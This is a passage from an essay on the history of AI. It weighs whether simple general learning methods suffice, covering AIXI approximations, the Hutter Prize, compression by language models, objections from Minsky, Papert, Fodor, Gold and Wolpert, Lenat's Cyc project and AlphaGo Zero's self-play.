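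Legg's second conclusion has held up better than Schmidhuber's faith in theorems. He showed that beyond a complexity of perhaps 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that a given predictor has the power in question, and he expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental. It did, but in deep learning the trained models are too complicated to analyse, rather than the algorithms themselves as he had expected.

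### Small games and a compressed encyclopedia

To build a version of AIXI that runs, researchers had to shrink the set of environments it considers. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* replaces all possible programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few. A tree whose structure takes five bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻⁵, so simple trees still count for more. A memory of five bits already allows 458,330 trees, but an algorithm called context tree weighting combines all their predictions by updating six nodes for each new bit. The agent then plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all.

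This agent used the same program to learn several small games, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man, without being given the rules. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) says that the approach can largely preserve AIXI's generality. That seems generous, because a tree that looks back a fixed number of bits cannot represent most of the patterns that a program can, and this family of agents never got far beyond small problems.

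To encourage progress, Hutter has also offered prizes since 2006 for compressing part of the English Wikipedia without losing any characters. Compressing a text requires finding its regularities, so he reasoned that a better compressor must in some sense be smarter. The size of the decompressing program counts too, which stops entrants from hiding the text inside it. According to the contest's official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record for the first billion bytes fell from 116.7 million bytes in 2019 to 110.8 million in September 2024. The eight awards listed there, including those for an earlier, smaller file, total just under €38,000.

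A 5% gain in five years is not much for a contest meant as a path to general intelligence. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, doubts that the better entries are more intelligent, since many exploit formatting and other conventions of Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize rules allow programs that work only on the contest file. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern's website, attributes the problem to the rule about size, which now excludes the models that produced AI progress. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would make up for its extra size only after 800 terabytes of text, and the contest file is one gigabyte.

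With looser limits on hardware, deep learning wins even though the program's size still counts. As of March 2026, the leader in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* is Fabrice Bellard's nncp, a transformer that compresses the same text to 107.3 million bytes. The decompressor accounts for only 0.6 million of those bytes because it contains no trained parameters. The program trains its network from scratch while it compresses, and the decompressor repeats the same training to recover the text. Each direction takes nearly three days. This is good evidence for the method claim on a small scale, because a short program with almost no built-in knowledge of English has beaten two decades of hand-tuned compressors.

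### Language models as compressors

Any predictor can serve as a compressor through arithmetic coding, a standard technique that stores a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) explains that training a language model therefore has the same goal as shortening the compressed text. When microgpt's loss falls from 3.3 to 2.37, the number of bits needed to store a letter falls from about 4.8 to 3.4 on average.

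In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter, tested how far this carries over to other kinds of data. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text.

| Data | Chinchilla | Specialised format |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of photographs | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

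A model trained on text thus beat formats that engineers had designed for images and sound. The percentages leave out the size of the model, which is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it is impractical for saving disk space. But the results show that it can find regularities in data quite unlike its training text, as a general predictor should.

### Forecast or hindsight?

The theory's followers deserve credit for forecasting that getting better at prediction would amount to getting more intelligent. Hutter backed this idea with money in 2006, when many researchers regarded the statistics of text as shallow. Training on next-token prediction has since produced models that can program and prove theorems. Hawkins and Blakeslee had also put prediction at the centre of intelligence, so this result doesn't favour Solomonoff's mathematics over their neuroscience. It does favour both over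 the view that machines mainly lacked rules. The theory did not show which approximation would work, or how much data and computing it would need. The people who knew the theory best mostly looked for a workable approximation elsewhere, in program search, proofs and small compressors.

The theory's account of why deep learning works came later. Classical statistics suggested that a network with more parameters than examples would memorise them and do badly on new cases, yet large networks often do well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) attributes this partly to a built-in bias towards simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that keeping a network's parameters small, a common practice in training, already strongly favours short programs. In the 1990s, Hinton and Schmidhuber had each looked for methods of finding simple networks.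 Ordinary training seems to do much of this without such methods, a result nobody had derived from Solomonoff's formula. Because the choice of programming language affects what counts as simple, it is easy to say afterwards that a successful network found a simple explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* holds that they do, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies it in its title. The difference matters for sequences such as the digits of π, which look random to anyone who counts how often each digit follows another, but which a short program can generate. Solomonoff's predictor would find that program, while a network that only learned frequencies would not.

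A system built on the theory's principle from the start is a fairer test of it. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a small network on a single grid puzzle, with no other data, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20–34% of the puzzles in its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. So a system that looks for short descriptions can solve some unfamiliar problems without outside knowledge. SOAR, another prize-winning system, starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on its own attempts to write programs. SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

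## Arguments that one general learner could not be enough

Legg's theorem sets a limit on simple learners that hardly matters in practice, but other critics expected such learners to reach their limits much sooner. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had led AI research at MIT, argued from long experience of analysing learning machines. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued from the way people combine ideas, and several mathematicians and statisticians argued from theorems. If these critics were right, large neural networks with little built-in structure should have failed at hard tasks such as grammar and reasoning.

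### Minsky's society of mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a large collection of small processes, or agents, none of them intelligent on its own. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end of the book, he wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick." He argued that one good method would never be enough, because every method sometimes fails and a mind with only one would then be stuck. People know several ways to reach most goals, can look at a problem from another angle, and remember how their methods have failed, so none of the methods has to be perfect.

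In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) applied this argument to neural networks. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, imagine the feel of the movement, recall what usually happens when people give things, and guess at Mary's motives. Minsky thought each of these needed its own way of representing knowledge, with managers to switch between them when one got stuck. He wanted to combine networks with symbolic programs, and complained that connectionists were trying to build learners with as little structure as possible. He wrote that such networks could not handle parsing, recursion (structures nested inside others of the same kind) or searches through branching possibilities, and could hardly do more than one thing at a time because they had no adequate short-term memory.

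Language models now do all of this with a network that repeats the same design in every layer. Minsky was right that the networks of 1990 lacked a short-term memory. Transformers have one of sorts, because attention lets them consult everything in their current input, and a model that writes out its reasoning can go back to earlier steps. But engineers supplied this memory with general mechanisms, without building separate agencies for scenes, habits and motives.

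Minsky could have replied that training builds the society of specialized parts he described. Researchers do find components with different jobs inside trained models. For example, some find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat whatever came next. Minsky may therefore be right about the internal structure of an intelligent system, but this doesn't help his case against a simple training method, because nobody designed those components. He also argued from the brain's many distinct regions, and Neural Networks and Deep Learning similarly answers that common principles could have produced them all. His view fits complete AI products better, since developers often connect a model to search engines, calculators and proof checkers.

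### Toy problems and quicksand

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) analysed perceptrons, simple networks that add up the weighted outputs of many detectors and output yes if the total passes a threshold. It proves that no perceptron can determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector covers only a small region of fixed size.

The proof uses a long figure whose two ends can each be drawn in two ways. At first the figure is in two pieces. Changing either end joins them, but changing both separates them again. Suppose the perceptron classifies a figure as connected when its total is above 0, and the original figure's total is −1. Changing the left end must then add more than 1, and so must changing the right end. No detector covers both ends, so changing both adds more than 2 and brings the total above 1. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

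The theorem is still true, but it assumes a single layer of fixed local detectors. In a deeper network, later layers can combine the outputs of earlier ones, and training can adjust every layer. The book's introduction also made a broader claim, based on experience. Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, which usually did well on very simple problems and much worse on harder ones. Making them bigger or running them longer seldom helped much. Minsky and Papert concluded that a machine could learn significant things at a significant rate only if it had significant structure to begin with.

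When backpropagation revived interest in neural networks, Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with an epilogue. They pointed out that backpropagation is only a way to calculate a gradient, so it still has the known weakness of hill-climbing, which can stop at a point that no small change improves. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) summarised their main worry that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because the theories relied on toy problems and no analysis showed that the networks would still work at a realistic size.

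Papert's example was a network that needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two binary digits were different. This combines two tasks, recognising 1-0 and recognising 0-1, and either is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that in certain situations, combining tasks can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. If that were typical, trying to train a single network to do everything would be hopeless.

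The warning was reasonable given the evidence at the time. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, on trying neural networks as a student in about 1981. His group's program learned the same two-digit task. On its first real problem, it ran overnight and through another day without settling on an answer, so the students went back to knowledge-based systems. Norvig guesses that it would have taken five seconds on today's computers. Liu also quotes Minsky's 1981 account of why he had given up on large random networks. Minsky decided that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he couldn't afford to build.

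The prediction that networks would scale badly has failed more clearly than any other in this dispute. Networks with billions of parameters seldom get badly stuck in training, apparently because some small change nearly always lowers the loss. Learning many subjects together has usually helped, since they share a language and many facts. But Papert was right that the optimists had no analysis to support them, and even today's scaling laws are mostly fitted to measurements rather than derived from a theory.

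In his foreword to a later reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) thought that Minsky and Papert had understood something that deep learning was probably still missing. This may be their habit of asking which tasks a learner is good for, rather than whether it is good in general. It is still hard to predict from a model's design which tasks it will do poorly.

### John loves the girl

Papert doubted that neural networks would still work when they were large, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they had the wrong design at any size. Their *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) starts from the observation that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist who learns English from a phrase book lacks this property, and could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without being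 able to say the reverse.

The argument continues as follows:

1. If thoughts, like sentences, are made of reusable parts, systematicity follows automatically, because the two thoughts about John contain the same parts in different places.
2. In a connectionist network, one state leads to another according to the strength of the connections, which reflects how often things went together in training. The structure of the thought plays no role.
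3. Such a network could therefore have one of the thoughts without being able to have the other.
4. People don't have gaps like this, and animals probably don't either. Nobody expects to find an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one where the triangle is larger.
5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although a network might serve as the hardware for a system of symbols.

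*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this left for connectionists. A network that can't explain systematicity is a poor theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the language-of-thought theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so the two sides couldn't be disagreeing about structure.

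The dilemma matters less to someone who wants to build a machine. If training by gradient descent produces a network that handles symbols properly, the simple method has worked, even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about what thinking requires. Their argument counts against the claim that a simple method is enough only if networks cannot learn to recombine parts reliably.

### Testing whether networks can recombine

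Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the question in an experiment called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one test, the network was trained on many commands that combined other verbs with other words, but on "jump" only by itself. It then failed on almost every command that combined "jump" with other words, which is the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

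In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer differently and got a very different result. The network practised on a long series of small invented languages instead of learning one. For each language, it received a few worked examples and a new instruction to carry out. The meanings of the words kept changing, so memorising them was useless, and the network had to learn to work them out from the examples.

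The researchers compared trained transformers with 25 people, who studied 14 examples from an invented language and then responded to 10 new instructions. The people gave the logically correct answer 80.7% of the time. The best of ten transformers averaged 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers by probability, and 100% when they took its most probable answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, partly because its training included them. With similar practice, transformers had error rates below 1% on tests of new words and word combinations in SCAN and a second benchmark, COGS. These tests did not cover new sentence structures.

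So an ordinary network can learn to recombine parts about as well as people do, at least in a small language. But Lake and Baroni designed the practice to require this ability, so the experiment doesn't show that networks would learn it from just any data. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that other methods also get nearly perfect scores, but need specially enlarged training data or major redesigns that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. The tests may also be too easy. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) suggests that one of SCAN's tests may require only a weak form of systematicity. The survey also distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations, which were the subject of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

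Language models have no trouble with John and the girl, perhaps because ordinary writing constantly puts familiar words into new combinations. But they have some gaps of this kind. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents and asked for the children, it was right only 33% of the time. Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the weakness lies in how training stores facts.

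*COGITAO* (2025) tests how well models combine operations on coloured grids, such as moving an object and then rotating it. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did reasonably well on familiar combinations, even with new objects and grid sizes, but much worse on new combinations of known operations. They also did better when the prompt called an operation "rotate90" than when it used a code such as "t1", so they relied partly on what they already knew about the words. Newer models have replaced both, but the results show that recombining ideas well in ordinary language doesn't guarantee doing so elsewhere.

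### Gold's theorem on learning a language

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem seemed to show that no general learner could acquire a grammar just by reading. His learner receives the sentences of a language one at a time, in any order, with every sentence appearing eventually, and names a grammar after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a set that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

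To see why, suppose the only possible sentences are "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on. A speaker repeats "ha" until the learner guesses that this is the whole language. The speaker then adds "ha ha" and uses only those two sentences until the learner guesses that they are the whole language, then adds "ha ha ha", and so on forever. If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the speaker keeps using the same finite set of sentences, and the learner never identifies that finite language. If the learner always makes the next guess, it changes its mind forever and never settles on the infinite language the speaker is using.

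Many linguists took this as evidence that children are born knowing a good deal about grammar. By the same reasoning, a network trained on text would fail unless its designers narrowed down the possible grammars in advance.

Gold's result assumes that sentences may arrive in any order, even one chosen to mislead, and this assumption fails in practice. Real text has fairly stable frequencies, so a learner can draw conclusions from what is missing. Suppose a richer grammar would produce a longer sentence 10% of the time. The chance of seeing none in 100 independent sentences is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the learner can safely choose the simpler grammar. Gold himself suggested that limiting the order of the sentences might avoid the problem. In 1969 James Horning proved that examples alone are enough for a broad class of grammars that assign probabilities to sentences. A language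 model also only has to make good predictions, which doesn't require the exact grammar.

Linguists have tested language models' grasp of grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the original study, GPT-2 passed about 82% of the pairs, compared with 89% for people. In 2023 the BabyLM contest limited training to 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by age thirteen, and the winning model scored about 85%. Because the model had no rules of grammar built in, its score is strong evidence that a general learner can acquire most of a language's grammar from a realistic number of examples.

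### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 applies to every learner and every subject. In its simplest form, it concerns functions that give one right answer for each of a finite number of inputs. Every learning method has the same expected error on unseen inputs when that error is averaged equally over all such functions.

There are eight possible inputs of three binary digits. Suppose each has the answer 0 or 1, and a learner sees the answers for five of them. There are eight ways to fill in the other three answers, and each of those three inputs has the answer 1 in four of the ways and 0 in the other four. Whatever the learner predicts for them, it will be right half the time, averaged over all eight ways.

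As an objection, the theorem implies that a universal learner is impossible and each kind of problem needs its own method. But the average gives every function equal weight, and nearly all functions are noise. A yes-or-no rule for inputs of 20 binary digits is a table of about a million answers. Fewer than one such table in 10²⁹ has a description even 100 bits shorter than the table itself, because there are too few short descriptions. The tables that describe real objects, sentences or diseases are nothing like a typical table.

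The theorem does rule out a learner with no assumptions. Minsky made the same point without the mathematics when he wrote that even a seemingly neutral network embodies an assumption about which things count as similar. But the necessary assumption can be very short. Solomonoff's preference for short programs can be stated in one line, and experience with transformers suggests that something equally general is enough for many subjects. Chollet draws the more moderate conclusion that even general intelligence is general only over some range of tasks, such as those people face.

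### Bias, variance and double descent

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat made the most practical of the mathematical objections in 1992. They considered what would happen if someone trained the same learner many times, each time on a different sample of data. Apart from noise that no learner can remove, its average squared error splits into two parts:

error = (average prediction − true value)² + average of (prediction − average prediction)²

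A learner's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose the true value is 10. A rigid learner predicts 7 from each of three samples, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. A flexible learner predicts 6, 10 and 14 from the same samples, so its bias is 0 but its variance is about 10.7. The rigid learner has the smaller error even though the flexible one is right on average.

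Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat concluded that a network flexible enough for a hard task would need a prohibitive number of examples to reduce its variance. Their solution was to design the right biases into the network. They thought that without such biases, the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception and learning, whatever hardware they ran on.

The equation is always true, but the expectation that variance would keep rising as a network gained parameters proved wrong. In 2019 the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the classical theory predicts. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, then falls again as the model keeps growing, often below its earlier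 minimum. At the peak, the model has essentially only one way to fit the data, and that fit may be contorted. A much larger model can fit the data in many ways, and ordinary training tends to find a smooth one.

Language models mostly avoided the objection more directly, by training on enough data. GPT-3 trained on more tokens than it had parameters, so it wasn't in the region beyond the peak. Image recognition provides a clearer test of whether more data can make up for less built-in structure. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. In 2020, researchers at Google trained transformers without most of that structure. With 1.3 million images, the transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million they did as well or better.

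Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat were right that built-in structure reduces the amount of data a learner needs. But they didn't foresee how much data companies would collect, so they wrongly concluded that learners couldn't master hard tasks without that structure.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

The parts of these objections that still hold are mostly about efficiency. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, taking account of how hard the tasks are. By this standard, a program that plays chess well after millions of games may be less intelligent than a person who plays fairly well after fifty. His ARC tests are meant to measure this with unfamiliar puzzles that need little knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to another grid.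 The third version consists of the games that Astra played.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0% | o3, December 2024: 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3: about 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | leading models at launch: under 1% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 54.8%, or 99.9% with its reasoning preserved |

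Chollet was largely right that larger text predictors would not be enough. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on far more data than GPT-3, scored only about 5% on the first test in 2024. Scores rose when developers used rewards to train models to reason at length before answering. But this was another general method, not a set of mechanisms for particular kinds of thinking, so it gives little support to Minsky.

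The ARC scores don't measure everything in Chollet's definition. For example, a count of Astra's actions leaves out the experience it had before the game began. The training text for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* contained roughly 15 trillion words, about 150,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of thirteen. The model also knows far more than any thirteen-year-old, and the child has sight, touch and whatever evolution has supplied, but the ratio is still large enough to suggest that people learn much more from each word. According to the BabyLM results, the difference is mainly outside grammar, because a model can learn most grammar from as many words as a child hears, but not mathematics or programming.

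Another weakness is learning after deployment, when most models' parameters no longer change. Models can still learn from the current conversation, just as Lake and Baroni's transformer learned new words with its parameters frozen, and they can write notes for later. But Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly halved when it could carry forward only its notes, so notes are not yet a full substitute for memory. Changing the parameters can damage older skills, an effect known since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. Papert's worry about putting many tasks into one network still applies when tasks are added one at a time, which often doesn't work well even though training on all of them together does.

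Physical skills lag furthest behind. Minsky observed in 1990 that robots could assemble intricate machinery in factories but not help with ordinary housework, because homes are too varied for precise rules. Learning was supposed to handle such variety, and for text it largely has. Robots have had less to learn from, since the internet contains an enormous amount of text but very little data on what people's hands feel and how hard they push. Robots may lag because they lack data or because movement needs more built-in structure, and the evidence so far doesn't show which.

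Performance also remains uneven in ways that people's abilities are not. Astra, for example, is nearly perfect at research-level mathematics but much weaker on AutomationBench. This is probably partly because developers can automate rewards for mathematics and programming but not for much office work. If so, better ways to judge open-ended work should reduce the unevenness. If it persisted even with good rewards, that would be better evidence for Minsky's view that different kinds of thinking need different machinery.

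## Whether knowledge had to come from people

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, distrusted elegant methods as much as Minsky did, but he thought machines mainly lacked knowledge. He reached this view by building programs that made discoveries. AM, from 1976, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but then stopped finding interesting concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, and in 1981 it designed a fleet that won a tournament in a space-battle game. Eventually it also stopped making discoveries. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he concluded that his programs had too little knowledge about the world to keep learning.

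### Lenat's catch-22

Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this experience into a general argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Edward Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules.

1. Knowledge does most of the work in solving hard problems. Dendral, an early expert system, worked out the structures of molecules. For one formula, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. What chemists know about bonds and mass spectra cut this to about a million, and rules for reading one more kind of measurement cut it to one.
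2. Specialised knowledge fails outside its field. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car has measles. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on general knowledge, or on analogies with something they know.
3. Learning is a hard problem too, so it also depends on knowledge. A program that knows little can't tell which new ideas are worth keeping.
4. People must therefore enter common knowledge by hand until the program knows enough to learn by reading.

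Lenat and Feigenbaum answered the apparent counterexample of babies by arguing that newborn brains are far from blank. Their list of things that would make AI easy if the world were simpler than it is also includes the approach that later won: "If only our neural net were big enough."

### Telling a computer that barns have no heads

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff read encyclopedia and newspaper articles, but mostly recorded what the writers had left out because every reader knew it. One of their examples was a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head is the horse's, so the staff entered that horses have heads and barns don't. They then looked for the most general version of the fact that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

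Cyc first stored each concept as a frame, a kind of form with slots for the concept's properties. Frames were awkward for statements such as "every married person married someone", so the team moved to a language based on formal logic. Most entries are true only by default and within a context. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how such a system reasons. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. The program's rules are that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules two at a time. A daughter is a child, so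 the person loves her. She has achieved something and the person saw it, so the person is happy and is therefore smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the program answers yes, with these steps as its explanation.

Chains of rules were unreliable because each rule was only usually true. If a chain has ten steps and each is independently right 95% of the time, the whole chain holds only about 60% of the time. The program was also slow because it had to find the few relevant rules among millions.

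### A ten-year job

In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd originally planned to encode a desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At a paragraph a day and 200 working days a year, that came to 150 person-years. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a person knows about a million things. One of their calculations used Minsky's guess of four new memories an hour, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours between birth and age 21.

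They expected that about a decade of hand entry and another of learning mainly by reading would produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. The system would then have to make discoveries of its own. They thought the programme might be possible by the end of the century, but were less sure of this than of the need for knowledge. The table compares their estimates for the hand-entered part with figures from Yuxi Liu's history of Cyc, as quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

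| | Estimate in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size | under a million frames | about 30 million assertions |
| Labour | about 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Duration | about 10 years | about 40 years |

The labour and cost can be compared directly, but the sizes cannot, because a frame can hold many assertions. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, says the first decade alone cost $100 million.

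The date when Cyc was expected to learn by reading kept moving. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, from 1989, Lenat expected Cyc to start a renaissance in machine learning, and expected colleagues to count him as a learning researcher again in the late 1990s. In a 1995 progress report, *CYC*, he put Cyc's total at about a million assertions and said the project was nearing the point where reading and learning could take over. In 2001 he hoped internet volunteers would help bring the total to 100 million by 2007, but two decades later Cyc had less than a third of that.

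Cyc was used commercially, for example to help a hospital find patients for clinical studies. But it never learned on its own at anything like the promised rate. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, called it awesome in scope but unwieldy. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Secrecy probably hurt its reception but can't fully explain it, because Cycorp offered a free subset for about fifteen years and nobody built a notable AI system on it.

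### Hanson hearts Cyc

In December 2008, Hanson defended Cyc during a long online debate with Yudkowsky about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko and thought Lenat had been wasting his life since. Hanson replied that anyone so impressed by Eurisko should take seriously the lesson its inventor had drawn from it, that AI researchers overrated architecture and underrated content. Hanson found Cyc's size and integration spectacular. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. He thought programs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before programs able to use ordinary human writing.

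Yudkowsky had argued earlier that month that AI systems would not import ready-made knowledge. Two programs that each learned about apples would store what they learned in different forms, so it would be easier for a new program to learn everything itself from raw examples. He also doubted that Cyc contained any knowledge, and suggested testing such a system by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after this change, but he thought Cyc would understand little beyond some simple mathematics.

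One commenter asked sceptically whether Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Leading language models later did roughly that, and none of them grew out of Cyc. Hanson had the order backwards, because machines learned to use ordinary writing without Cyc's help. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format.

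Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but a developer can now get ready-made knowledge by downloading a model someone else trained, and many products start this way. Companies can also pass skills between different models by training one on another's output. DeepSeek improved smaller models from Alibaba and Meta this way, using about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with its own models. And although language models do learn for themselves, they first learn almost entirely from statements in human languages, which Yudkowsky had thought a poor way to get knowledge into a computer.

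### Reading without a primer

Lenat based his case for entering knowledge by hand on sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. In 1995 Lenat said that statistics could not resolve such cases, while anyone who knew a few things about police and demonstrators would find them trivial. Hector Levesque and colleagues later turned such sentences into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019 neural networks trained on text were answering about 90% of its questions correctly. Some of these networks may have relied on shallow associations between words, but current models handle new examples easily.

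In MIT Technology Review's 2016 article *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, Lenat said that mastering Go was very different from holding prolonged conversations on which lives might depend. Within seven years, machines without any common-sense knowledge entered by hand were holding long conversations with millions of people, though not always reliably enough for lives to depend on them.

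The catch-22 did not hold because a program can learn something from a sentence without understanding it. Lenat pictured reading as translating each sentence into logic, which yields nothing useful if the program misreads it. A network that predicts the next token can start by learning which tokens are common, then which ones go together, and eventually grammar and facts. Each gain lowers the loss, so the network doesn't need a minimum amount of knowledge before it can learn from text. Language models skipped the first of Lenat and Feigenbaum's three stages, which were hand entry, reading and discovery.

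The argument was right that models that start with more knowledge learn faster. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and DeepSeek's reasoning experiment worked because the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text. Lenat was also right that a general system needs far more knowledge than the AI programs of the 1980s had, but he greatly underestimated how much. At ten words each, Cyc's 30 million assertions would come to 300 million words, about one fifty-thousandth of the text used to train *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. People did supply the knowledge, mostly through text they had written for each other.

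### Go without human games

The strongest evidence that a learner doesn't need human knowledge came from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had started by imitating human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. David Silver and colleagues then built AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

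AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which looks at the board and its recent history and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 to 1. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. They concentrate on moves that the network likes or that have turned out well in earlier simulations. The share of simulations that a move receives is then a better guide than the network's first guess, and becomes its new target. Training minimises:

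loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the game's actual result, p is the network's probability for a move and π is the move's share of the simulations. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 and the search used 960 of its 1,600 simulations on that move, training pushes the probability towards 0.6. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

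In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips where the older program had used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

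The researchers also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. Human games were therefore unnecessary for learning Go, and imitating them eventually led to weaker play.

This is impressive support for the claim that a simple method can be enough, but Go suits self-play unusually well. The rules fit on a page, they define exactly who has won, and a computer can simulate them perfectly with very little computation. Everything about good play follows from them. The designers also built in the search procedure and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Self-play can also leave weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman program that had also learned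 from self-play, with an encircling trick that human amateurs could copy.

### StarCraft and Dota

Two projects used video games to test whether self-play would work where players act continuously and can't see everything. Their developers' papers show that the two projects used human knowledge quite differently.

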